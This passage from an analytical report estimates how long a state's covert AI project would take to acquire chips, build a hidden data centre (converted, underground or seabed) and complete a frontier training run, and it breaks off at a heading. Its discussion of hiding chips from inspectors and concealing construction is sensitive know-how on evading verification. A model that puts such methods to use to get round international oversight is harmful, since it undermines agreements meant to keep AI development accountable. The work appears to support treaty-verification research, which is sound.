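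A declared fab could supply a covert project by under-reporting its output. If a country hypothetically made 500,000 H100e a year and hid 10% of them, the project would receive about 4,000 a month. Inspectors inside the fab would try to prevent this. In Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would order factories to supply only licensed customers, and auditors would check deliveries.

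Building a secret fab is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten judge it infeasible for frontier AI chips now and for the next several years because the plant would be so large and complex. They add that a fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. A leading-edge fab takes several years to build even openly, and a secret one would need machines from suppliers that governments already watch. A project that lasts less than about five years would therefore probably get no frontier chips from a hidden fab.

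### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how many chips might be missing by subtracting the chips with known owners from the world total. Using Epoch AI's data, they traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expected further work could trace many of these, which would leave "on the order of a million", or about 5% of the total.

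The last step, from 4.5 million to 1 million, is a judgement rather than a calculation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership says that Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown of the "Other" category. A single accounting error can also be as large as the final estimate of missing chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April 2026 correction for double-counted Oracle chips, which had added about 1 million H100e to "Other". The entry equates 1 million H100e with about 5% of the total, so the 20.2 million "chips" are almost certainly H100e.

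Koopmanschap and Barten treat their figure as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. It could be much too high, because the chips probably belong to many unrelated owners. It could also be too low, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. For instance, the chips missing from Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's sites had a known owner. A state could also hide some of the chips that Koopmanschap and Barten attributed to its companies.

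### Chips one state could hide

The AI Futures Project estimated how much AI computing capacity China could divert before the 2029 agreement in its *Plan A*. It assumed that China began a year in advance and ran the effort competently, and that the United States competently carried out the plan's policies. It expected China to obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

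The reasoning for the low share is that most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and that governments could trace most of the others through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The scenario puts the world total at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The interval would then be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, with a median of about 0.75% of the total. In the branch with a covert project, the group gives that project only about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25%.

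These percentages are shares of the world's chips and would be much larger as shares of China's. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about a tenth of world capacity at the end of 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* later put American capacity at about 16 times China's, which would make China's share 6% at most. If either ratio held in 2029, a stock of 1.5 million H100e would equal between a twelfth and an eighth of China's total. Tracing 98.5% of the world's chips could therefore still miss a substantial part of one country's.

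The two estimates measure different things. Koopmanschap and Barten used public data from around the end of 2025 to estimate the worldwide gap in ownership records, whatever the owners intended. The AI Futures Project estimated how many chips one determined state could hide in 2029 from a government with far better access to records. Its median is larger in absolute terms only because the project expects ten times as many chips to exist by then. Scaled to the 20.2 million H100e of 2025, the project's estimate would be about 20,000 to 280,000 H100e, with a median of 150,000. Applying the 5% gap to 2029 would give 10 million H100e, but that assumes governments with legal powers could trace chips no better than researchers using public sources.

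Past smuggling is a reason to doubt the lower estimate. Smugglers brought about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity into China through 2025, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. But they had two years, and they faced export controls that the United States enforced unevenly. Some of their chips were also later discovered, whereas the interval counts only chips that China can take without being detected. Which estimate is more accurate depends mainly on how much better governments would become at tracing chips once an agreement gave them a reason to try.

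### How long the chips take to arrive

If a project begins with some chips and receives more at a steady rate, the wait is simple to calculate:

months of waiting = (chips needed − starting stock) ÷ net monthly inflow

Net inflow is the number of chips that arrive each month minus those the project loses to seizures and failures. The table uses the illustrative 4,000 H100e a month from a declared fab and Epoch AI's medians for smuggling in 2024 and 2025.

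| Chips needed | Starting stock | 4,000 a month | 13,000 a month | 40,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | none | 2.5 months | under 1 month | under 1 month |
| 100,000 H100e | none | 25 months | 8 months | 2.5 months |
| 100,000 H100e | 50,000 | 13 months | 4 months | just over 1 month |
| 1 million H100e | none | 21 years | 6.4 years | 25 months |
| 1 million H100e | 500,000 | 10 years | 3.2 years | 13 months |

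The right-hand column assumes that one project receives every chip that smugglers brought into China in 2025. A project that received a quarter of those chips would need ten months to collect 100,000 H100e and more than eight years to collect 1 million. Under a strict agreement, the inflow could fall close to zero. The project could then wait indefinitely for any missing chips, and the size of the facility would depend on how many chips it had at the start.

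The AI Futures Project's median implies a faster inflow than any of these. Collecting 1.5 million H100e in a year requires 125,000 a month, three times the estimated rate of smuggling in 2025. As a share of the world's chips, though, this inflow is about a third of the 2025 rate.

### Stockpiling before an agreement

A state that expects an agreement can start collecting chips while it negotiates. According to the Institute for Progress, news of the planned HBM controls leaked nearly six months before they took effect, and Huawei used the time to build up its reserve. Treaty negotiations would probably give a state at least as much notice.

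Obtaining chips does not delay the project if it has enough of them by the time its building has power. Assuming one year of construction, the estimates for the earlier stage imply that a state site with suitable electrical equipment would have power 15 to 18 months after the decision. A new site with large transformers or turbines would take 30 to 48 months. To collect 100,000 H100e in 15 months, the project would need about 6,700 a month, half the 2024 smuggling rate. If a new site took 30 months, it would need about 3,300 a month. Chips are therefore unlikely to delay a project of this size if it begins well before controls tighten.

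To get 1 million H100e, the project would have to obtain 67,000 a month to be ready in 15 months, or 33,000 a month to be ready in 30. Starting a year before the decision to build would reduce these rates to about 37,000 and 24,000. Even the reduced rates would be close to or above half the rate at which chips were smuggled into China in 2025, so a state would probably have to take many of the chips from its own companies.

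Stockpiling chips is expensive, but a large state could afford it. At the Earthmade price of $35,000 per chip, servers with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.5 billion. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would raise the total to between $5 billion and $7 billion.

### How ageing chips penalise a slow project

Chips keep most of their speed in storage, but faster ones are released in the meantime. The Institute for Progress found that developers had used earlier generations of chips for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the 2022 H100. A year-old chip stored for 30 to 48 months while a new site was built would be three and a half to five years old when the site started running.

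Collecting chips for longer can even leave a project further behind. Suppose a builder starts with none and receives 40,000 H100e a month, while the record site has 1 million and doubles every seven months. After *t* months the builder's capacity, as a share of the record, is:

40,000 × *t* ÷ (1,000,000 × 2^(*t*/7))

The builder's share of the record site's capacity peaks at 15% after about ten months, when the builder has roughly 400,000 H100e and the record site has 2.7 million. After two years the builder has 960,000 H100e, but its share has fallen to 9%. A higher steady inflow would raise the peak without delaying it. An inflow that grew as newer chips became available would delay the peak. If the builder's starting stock exceeded about ten months of deliveries, its share would fall from the beginning.

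If an agreement froze the frontier, the penalty would disappear because every delivery would raise the builder's share, although the old chips would still need more power.

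## Building the facility and switching it on

Crews can start work once the builder has a site, a power supply and chips, or at least firm delivery dates for them. Companies building openly usually take one to two years to go from bare ground to a working data hall, although xAI converted a factory in four months. The time added by secrecy would depend mainly on the type of site.

### From bare ground to a live hall

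Crews first clear and level the land, lay drains and cable ducts, and pour the foundations. Racks of AI chips are so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs instead of the raised floors common in older data centres (Goldman and Rapp, 2026, *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center powering the future*). The crews then put up a steel frame, add the roof and close the walls, which completes the shell.

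Electricians connect the transformers and switchgear to the racks and install backup generators and batteries. Other crews set up the cooling plant and lay the pipes that carry water or another coolant into the hall. Network crews connect the racks with optical fibre. OpenAI says the fibre in its Abilene data centre could circle the Earth 16 times.

Electricians test the first hall's circuits and safety switches, and mechanics check its cooling system for leaks. They can then turn on the hall's power while other crews are still building the rest of the site.

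Many of these tasks can overlap. Factories can assemble power and cooling modules while crews prepare the ground, and other crews can build the substation while the shell goes up. Some contracts let construction start before the design is final, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Building Data Centers*. But the frame needs a foundation, delicate equipment needs a dry space, and chips can't run under load without working power and cooling. A delay to any of these tasks delays the first hall.

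Meta installed chips in climate-controlled fabric structures before the permanent concrete walls were ready, according to *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a review by the satellite analytics company SynMax. Crews were clearing the land on 27 April 2025, and the first structures were standing by 22 June. The project was the fastest of the 138 American projects in the review, but SynMax left such projects out of its median build times, partly because they carry more operational risk.

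### Epoch AI's measurements

Epoch AI tracks large American campuses from the first visible land clearing to first power, and then to 1 GW of total power. Its database covered 13 American sites at launch in November 2025. The time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, including projections for sites that had not yet reached it. The 1-year figure is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

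Epoch AI expected five sites to reach 1 GW in the first seven months of 2026. These forecasts can be checked against a later Epoch AI listing, from around mid-2026. The listing gives only the power available to the computing equipment, so the table multiplies it by 1.2 to 1.4, the factors Epoch AI uses by default to include cooling and other overheads.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Computing power, mid-2026 | Approximate total power |
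|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.2–1.5 GW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.5–1.7 GW |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026 (borderline) | below 676 MW | below 0.95 GW |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.8–0.95 GW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.0–1.2 GW |

New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had clearly passed 1 GW, and Abilene was at or near it. Fayetteville and Prometheus seem to have fallen short, but the gap is within the margin of error. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

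The time from first power to 1 GW is also uncertain. At Colossus 2, industry analysts reported six months of work to reach 200 MW, so a 12-month total would leave about six months to get from there to 1 GW. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to take longer, with 18 months between the opening of its first phase and full operation, although that campus is larger than 1 GW.

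The date a hall first receives power is often inferred. If Epoch AI has no direct evidence of it, Epoch assumes that the hall starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished. American sites that generate their own power took 13 months on average to reach their first operational phase, so the assumed 150 days could account for more than a third of the total. If the true interval were 100 or 200 days, the estimate would be off by 50 days.

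The 150 days also include installing racks and connecting the network. In this report, the construction stage ends when electricity first reaches the computing equipment, and some of that work may happen later. Epoch AI's figures may therefore slightly overstate the length of this stage, and adding a full installation period to them would count some weeks twice.

Infrequent images and permits create further errors. Low-resolution satellite images arrive about every three days, but clouds can hide the site, and detailed images are sporadic. Permits record a site's progress only at particular moments. By the time a new document or image shows that a site has passed 1 GW, its capacity may already be 1.2 or 1.5 GW. Companies also define "operational" differently. Some use the date a site first draws power, while others wait until the computing clusters are online.

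### What the 122 days at Colossus 1 leave out

xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days by converting a factory, and the site had only 100,000 H100e at first. Some accounts overstate what xAI built in that time. OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2* says xAI built the site "from scratch" in 122 days and credits it with about 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and 30,000 newer ones, a total reached through later expansion.

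The 122 days leave out the search for a building, the training run and much of the work on the grid connection. On a July 2024 image reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the Memphis utility marked an existing 8 MW substation and a future 150 MW one. Running 100,000 H100s takes about 130 MW. The utility reported in May 2025 that the site was receiving 150 MW, and it expected to provide another 150 MW that autumn. xAI used gas turbines to make up the difference, and aerial photographs showed 35 of them by April 2025.

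The 122 days are still a useful measure of how long a company took to fit out an existing shell when it had the money, the chips and temporary power. The figure is close to the 150 days Epoch AI allows between a finished roof and first operation, but the agreement is only modest support because the 150 days are a default assumption.

xAI's second site started almost as quickly. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, which relays figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Colossus 2 reached 200 MW in six months. xAI found much of the power across the state border. It bought a former power plant in Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI’s Colossus 2*.

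### Stargate Abilene

OpenAI's Abilene site is a better guide to building on open land. According to Bisnow, companies such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, all three of which are involved in Abilene, take about 15 months to build large clusters. Construction at Abilene began in 2024, and a satellite image from 26 September 2025 indicates that the first two buildings were probably fully operational by then.

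Epoch AI estimated that each building uses 147 MW, after comparing six sources whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW. At that power, one building could run about 100,000 H100s, and the site would need seven buildings to reach 1 GW. Epoch AI forecast that it would reach 1 GW in July 2026, about ten months after the image of the first two buildings. Like Colossus 1, the site was to use gas generation first and add grid power later.

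A builder who wants 100,000 H100e would therefore need about 15 months, the time to the first buildings. One who wants a gigawatt would need about two years. Neither figure includes much time for a change of plan, which can happen even at a favoured site. OpenAI, for example, later withdrew from an expansion at Abilene, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes.

### Delays in 2026

Many other projects are running late. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported, using SynMax's satellite data, that almost 40% of American data centre projects risked falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that these included sites for Microsoft and OpenAI that would miss their deadlines by more than three months, although the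 companies denied any delays. A white paper from Oxford's Smith School and the financial firm Marex reached a similar figure. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) attributes the delays to physical constraints and to companies announcing capacity that may arrive years late or never.

In the same month, SynMax reported that builds had become five months faster. Both findings can be true, because the delays are measured against the companies' promises, and a project can be faster than past ones but still miss an unrealistic deadline. The speedup SynMax reported applies only to projects that break ground. SynMax also sells construction forecasts, so it has an interest in showing that older forecasts are out of date.

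Analysts also disagree about how many projects have started and how much capacity has been added, so a percentage of late projects is hard to interpret. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate by Sightline Climate, a data company, that up to 11 GW of capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction and only 5 GW was being built. SemiAnalysis replied that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. It argued that Sightline mostly tracks large announced projects, many of them speculative. For 2025, Sightline estimates that almost 6 GW was added, while SynMax estimates about 11 GW in the United States.

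The Ajman data centre in the UAE shows how far a project can slip. It is designed for 100 MW, enough for about 77,000 H100s. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground and would finish within 15 months. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken that month showed unfinished foundations. Khazna then gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase, 26 months after its original announcement. The Federation of American Scientists considers this date more realistic, since most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

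These delays matter to an estimate for a covert project mainly because they show that planned schedules can be too optimistic. The project's managers could be just as optimistic, even though they make no public promises. Equipment shortages would probably delay a covert project less than they delay companies, but a government can't train experienced electricians quickly.

### Why the measured sites are a biased sample

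Epoch AI's database includes a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion. This leaves out most failures, so its sites are not typical of all the data centres that companies set out to build. SynMax counted nearly 600 projects, totalling over 30 GW, that developers had once said would come online in 2026. By April, only about 200 projects with 10 GW still seemed likely to do so.

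The owners are also unusually rich and lose a lot of money when a site opens late. They have built many data centres and can reuse designs, suppliers and crews. A state might have as much urgency and money, but its covert project would have fewer suppliers and less experience. The fast sites in the sample are therefore better evidence of what is physically possible than of what a secret project would achieve.

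The sample has few small sites, because Epoch AI generally includes only those that will have at least 100 MW of power for computing when complete. With chips two years newer than the H100, a facility with 100,000 H100e would need about 50 MW. The shortage of small sites could bias the estimate in the other direction, since a small site needs less equipment and fewer workers. But SynMax found that large American projects finish as quickly as smaller ones and sometimes faster. Its sample was 94% large campuses, so the comparison with small sites is weak.

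Published ranges for ordinary construction differ partly because they have different end points. Sightline gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months. OpenSpace, which sells construction software, gives 12 to 24 months for large sites built in phases. *Computing at Sea* (2026), a paper on offshore data centres, gives 18 to 36 months from groundbreaking to full capacity. An estimate of the time to first power should stay near the lower end of these ranges.

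### Converting an existing building

Converting an existing building is the quickest option because the shell is already in place. Colossus 1 and Epoch AI's 150-day allowance suggest that this takes four to five months for an open project. The building still needs a strong floor, enough space outside for cooling equipment, and a suitable power supply. The former Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, which OpenAI plans to use, already has a substation.

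Secrecy would slow the conversion mainly by making the workforce less efficient. Vetted crews would probably be smaller, and managers might have to schedule jobs one after another that a company would run at the same time. Mistakes by workers who don't know the building's purpose would add further delay. The conversion took four months at Colossus 1, so it would take a year if these problems tripled that time. The factor of three is a judgement, but a much larger one would need a specific cause, such as a missing power supply.

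Teague and colleagues consider an ordinary-looking industrial building the easiest of the hidden options they compare, but they don't estimate how long the work would take.

### Building underground

The time needed to build an underground site depends mainly on whether the space already exists. In an existing mine or tunnel, crews can skip most of the digging, and the job resembles a conversion. They still have to bring everything through a few entrances, which limits how many teams can work at once. Heat is also a problem because it has to leave the rock through shafts, pipes or water. If these constraints doubled the time for a conversion above ground, the work would take between eight months and two years.

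Digging a new underground space has to come before almost everything else. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a building of about 2,000 square metres for 10,000 chips, so 100,000 chips would need about 20,000 square metres. No public source gives a build time for an underground training facility, so for illustration we assume an eight-metre ceiling and a team that removes 10,000 cubic metres of rock a month. The team would need 16 months to remove the 160,000 cubic metres, before allowing for access tunnels and cooling equipment. More teams could dig faster if the site had enough entrances, and electricians could start in finished chambers while digging continued elsewhere.

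Scher and Thiergart note that methods for detecting underground construction may be unable to distinguish a data centre from other projects. An observer who notices the digging might therefore not know to count it as the start of a data centre's construction time.

### Building on the seabed

The seabed cluster that Teague and colleagues examined is technically possible, but only for a well-resourced state willing to spend much more money and time. It would make sense only if the owner valued concealment above cost and performance.

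The researchers' underwater design has 75 to 100 sealed pods, each using 2 MW, which is more power than any independently verified underwater pod has used. Ships would have to prepare the seabed, lower the pods and connect the cables, and this work could be the largest extra cost compared with a site on land. The network adds to the delay because technicians can't easily reach a failed connection under water, so the builder would have to install many spare links and chips in advance. The researchers call this a severe scheduling penalty.

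Existing underwater data centers are far smaller than frontier training facilities. Microsoft's largest underwater module used 240 kW. The Chinese company Highlander finished the first phase of a partly submerged site near Shanghai in October 2025 and began operating it at 2.3 MW seven months later, in May 2026. xAI needed less time than that for the entire conversion at Colossus 1, which was more than 50 times larger. But commercial demand may have set Highlander's pace, and a state could move faster.

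*Computing at Sea* is more favourable to offshore construction. It estimates that purpose-built platforms cost $15 million to $25 million per 10 MW, about as much as building on expensive urban land, and expects them to be quicker to deploy. But these are commercial platforms that technicians can service and nobody needs to hide. Those advantages would probably disappear for a sealed cluster on the seabed. Teague and colleagues expect factory production of pods to reduce the extra cost only after significant investment.

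### Workers and project size

A large site needs far more labour than a small one. Goldman and Rapp write that construction can employ thousands of people over many months, while a typical finished data centre supports fewer than 200 local jobs. Skilled trades are already scarce in the United States. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from CSIS, lists skilled labour as a fourth constraint on AI construction, after chips, money and power.

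Suppose each megawatt takes five person-years of work on site. The figures below are for H100 chips, which need the most power, and equal the total labour divided by the number of workers.

| Capacity | Labour | With 500 workers | With 2,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e (13 MW) | 65 person-years | under 2 months | under 1 month |
| 100,000 H100e (130 MW) | 650 person-years | 16 months | 4 months |
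| 1 million H100e (1,300 MW) | 6,500 person-years | 13 years | 39 months |

The figure of five person-years per megawatt is an assumption and may be too high. Gizmodo's *Coming Soon From the People Behind ICE Detention Camps* describes a camp for over 1,000 workers at a planned 1.6 GW site in Texas. If 1,000 people were the whole workforce and stayed for two years, the site would take 1.25 person-years per megawatt. The true figure is probably higher, because the camp may house only part of the workforce. Newer chips would reduce the labour, because the site would need less power and cooling.

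The table's shortest times are unrealistic because, however many workers are available, concrete has to harden and crews have to finish the shell before they can install most of the equipment. This sequence determines how long it takes to build a facility for 10,000 H100e, so using a small vetted crew would cause little delay, but for 1 million H100e the limit could be the number of workers.

Workforce limits may explain why a site's size affects construction time less for companies than it would for a covert builder. A company can bring in more crews and build several halls at once, so a larger campus need not take much longer. A covert builder that did the same would have to vet and supervise thousands more people. If it kept its workforce small instead, construction time would grow almost in proportion to the size of the site.

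### Low and high estimates

The table below gives the time from the start of work on site to first power for a facility with about 100,000 H100e. These times assume that equipment arrives when crews need it, because any longer wait is counted as pre-construction. A four-month conversion leaves less time for deliveries than a year of new construction, so a late transformer would delay the conversion more and reduce the time it saves.

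| Type of site | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted building | 4 months | 12 months | Colossus 1, then three times as long |
| New building above ground | 12 months | 30 months | Fast open projects, then twice the 15 months for sites like Abilene |
| Existing mine or tunnel | 8 months | 24 months | Twice the time for a converted building |
| New underground site | 18 months | 48 months | Digging for about a year or nearly three, plus fitting out |
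| Seabed | 24 months | no defensible limit | At least twice the time for a new building |

The low estimates for sites above ground assume that secrecy causes almost no delay. That is possible for a state with experienced, vetted crews and a standard design, but it shouldn't be the default assumption. A reasonable central range is 6 to 9 months for a converted building and 15 to 24 months for a new one. The figures in the upper half of the table are based on how long openly built projects took, while those for underground and seabed sites are mostly judgement.

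A facility with 10,000 H100e would probably finish near the low end of the ranges above, because a small crew could do the work and many existing buildings have enough space. A site for 1 million H100e could still power its first hall within those ranges, but the remaining halls would take longer. Open projects have taken roughly six months to a year to get from first power to a gigawatt. A covert builder with only 2,000 workers and older chips could need more than two years for the same expansion.

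## From first power to a finished training run

When the computing equipment first gets power, crews usually still have racks to install, and engineers have to make the chips work as one machine. They test the cluster, train small trial models and then start the main run, or pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths or programming problems, and training strengthens whatever produced good results. For a covert facility with 100,000 H100e, the whole stage would probably take 5 to 18 months.

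### Installing and testing the cluster

The number of racks depends heavily on the age of the chips. If four servers with eight H100s each fit in a rack, 100,000 chips fill about 3,100 racks. With Blackwell chips, at 72 to a rack and about 2.5 H100e each, the same capacity needs only about 560. At an assumed rate of 30 racks a day, installation would take three and a half months with the older chips and less than three weeks with the newer ones. Epoch AI's 150-day allowance already covers some of this work.

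New hardware often has problems that appear only when many servers run together. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists some that a team met while training Solar Open on 60 servers with Nvidia's B200 chips. The model has 102 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). A standard programming tool didn't yet support the software version the chips needed, so some code failed to compile. Throughput fell by 22% when the team went from 16 servers to 60, and they had to reorganise how the servers shared the work to recover it. Processes competing for the same files once delayed the start of training by more than eight hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have about 12,500 servers, roughly 200 times as many as the team used.

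Experienced engineers can greatly shorten these delays. Before training starts, the chips have to open connections to one another. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that this can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports about 200 seconds with 98,000 chips at Meta, which had rewritten the communication software. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

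### Failures during training

In most large runs, every chip has to finish its share of a step before any chip can begin the next. A normal step at Meta takes about 20 seconds. If one chip fails, they all stop. Software then replaces the faulty server, and the run resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart.

| Cluster | Chips | Reported reliability |
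|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, MegaScale (2024, historical) | over 10,000 | More than 100 recoveries in a run of several weeks |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024, historical) | 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days; over 90% of time spent training |
| ByteDance, ByteRobust | 9,600 | 97% of time spent training over three months |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 95–97% of time spent training |
| Meta, largest scale | about 100,000 | A failure every 18 minutes; 44% of time spent training, or 80% with a new method |

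The first three rows come from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, and the last two from Salpekar and colleagues.

At 100,000 chips, a failure occurs every 18 minutes, which is more often than the smaller job would suggest. Meta's 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight chips per server, the same rate on 100,000 chips would mean a failure every 50 minutes. *FFTrainer* puts the time between failures for an individual chip at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, which implies a failure every 48 to 60 minutes across 100,000 chips. A project that planned its run from experience on a smaller cluster could therefore badly underestimate how often the run would be interrupted.

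Restarting all 100,000 chips took Meta up to 10 minutes, which left only 8 of every 18 minutes for training. Its engineers then divided the chips into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue training. This cut the lost time to 3 minutes per failure. The engineers measured the time saved on 98,000 chips, but they tested the effect on the model's quality with only 256 chips and extrapolated.

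Old or roughly handled chips could fail too often for these methods to be adequate. If failures came twice as often, every 9 minutes, a cluster that took 10 minutes to restart would make almost no progress, while one that took 3 minutes would still train about two-thirds of the time.

Some faults corrupt the calculation without stopping it. At Meta, such faults in seven servers caused 37 interruptions, and engineers spent between several hours and several days tracing each cause. In one case, a faulty server had corrupted 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters. A covert team would have to trace these faults without the manufacturer's help.

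### People, data and software

Few people have run training at this scale. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier development. Meta's paper on recovering from failures, which covers only one part of the software, has 23 authors. A project also needs people for data, networking, training methods and evaluation, so a core team of 100 to 300 specialists seems reasonable, though the number is a matter of judgement.

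AI tools could replace some of that labour. *My picture of the present in AI*, an informal set of guesses from April 2026, estimates that such tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. Its estimate of the speed-up in overall AI progress is much lower, at 1.15 to 1.2 times, because progress also depends on computing power. These figures may already be out of date, and a covert team might have to avoid tools that run on another company's servers.

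Larger training runs need more text. A comment under the same post suggests about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) for each parameter that the model uses at a time. For a run of 10^27 operations, this gives 1.2 trillion such parameters and about 144 trillion tokens. Collecting and cleaning that much text takes months, but a team can do it on ordinary computers during construction. Data and software delay the project only if the team starts on them late.

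### How long the main run takes

The length of a run follows from a simple formula:

training time = total computation ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training, averaged over the whole run. Suppose a run needs 5 × 10^26 operations, and each chip performs up to 10^15 a second at 40% utilisation. On 100,000 H100e:

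5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

On 500,000 H100e, the same run takes about 29 days.

The 40% also has to include time lost to interruptions. If the chips reach 50% of their peak while training and train 80% of the time, overall utilisation is 40%. If they train only 44% of the time, as Meta's did before the change, utilisation falls to 22% and the run takes 263 days. Recovery software that raised training time from 44% to 80% would save almost four months.

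The assumed speed may be too low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its H100e on calculations with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 performs at 1.979 × 10^15 a second. Less precise numbers make each operation faster but can make training less stable. According to another comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, frontier developers now probably use 8-bit numbers for most pretraining. At the same utilisation, 8-bit training would shorten the 145 days to 73.

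The total of 5 × 10^26 is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Developers rarely publish these totals. When it has no details of a model's hardware or size, Epoch AI infers the computation from the model's test scores. In checks against models whose computation was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

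Newer estimates are informal. *My picture of the present in AI* first gave a guess of 10^27 operations for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, later lowered to perhaps 5 × 10^26. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* gives 1.3 × 10^27 for a leading model of 2026 and projects 2 × 10^28 for 2028. The 2026 figure matches what 200,000 H100s could do in three months at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, so it partly reflects the computing power available and isn't an independent measure of what developers used.

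The table applies the formula at 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation. The totals for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are Epoch AI's.

| Size of run | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | 2 months | 6 days | under 1 day |
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 3.6 months | 11 days | 1 day |
| Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | 4 years | 4.8 months | 2 weeks |
| Informal estimate for 2026 (1.3 × 10^27) | 10 years | 12 months | 5 weeks |
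| Informal projection for 2028 (2 × 10^28) | 159 years | 16 years | 19 months |

A facility with 10,000 H100e could repeat the large training runs of 2023 and 2024 in a few months, but it couldn't complete a frontier-scale run of 2026 soon enough to be useful. With 1 million H100e, the main run would take weeks, and installing and testing the chips would probably take longer than training.

### Trial runs and reinforcement learning

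A mistake in the training recipe can waste the whole main run, so teams first train a series of small models and use the results to predict how a large one will behave. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, called such experiments essential before a long pretraining run. On 100,000 H100e, a trial with 1% of the computation used to train Grok 4 would take about a day and a half, so 20 in sequence would take a month. A team with access to another cluster could do many of these trials before the building had power.

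Extra chips shorten reinforcement learning less than they shorten pretraining, because the model has to write out its attempts before it can be trained on them, and each round builds on the last. Older eight-chip servers make this worse. A very large model doesn't fit in one of them, so it has to be split across several, which exchange data for each token the model writes. According to a comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, a model too large for its hardware can run so slowly that developers can't fit enough rounds into about three months. A covert team with H100s might therefore choose a smaller model than its pretraining capacity would allow.

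### What secrecy changes

The B200s caused problems even though they come from the market leader, Nvidia, whose tools have many users. Domestic chips have fewer users, so they would probably cause more problems, with fewer published solutions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that thanks to Huawei, China has abundant computing power to train a model like Claude Mythos. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* replies that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips because they are better. Huang was arguing for permission to sell in China, so his claim is weak evidence that a large run on Huawei chips would go smoothly.

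Secrecy also limits outside help. A company can call the chip maker's engineers or hire someone who has solved the same problem elsewhere. A covert team can read published methods, including Meta's, but still has to turn them into working software. A state that quietly reassigned an experienced team from one of its own companies would avoid much of this delay.

These considerations give the following ranges for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100e:

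| Step | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining installation and testing | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
| Trial runs on the new cluster | 2 weeks | 1 month | 3 months |
| Main run | 2.5 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
| Total | 5 months | 10 months | 19 months |

The main-run figures come from the formula, with 8-bit numbers in the low estimate and 22% utilisation in the high one. The other figures are mostly judgement. The high estimate assumes that the team eventually solves its technical problems. A first attempt that failed halfway would add several more months.

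### Why a first run may fall short of the frontier

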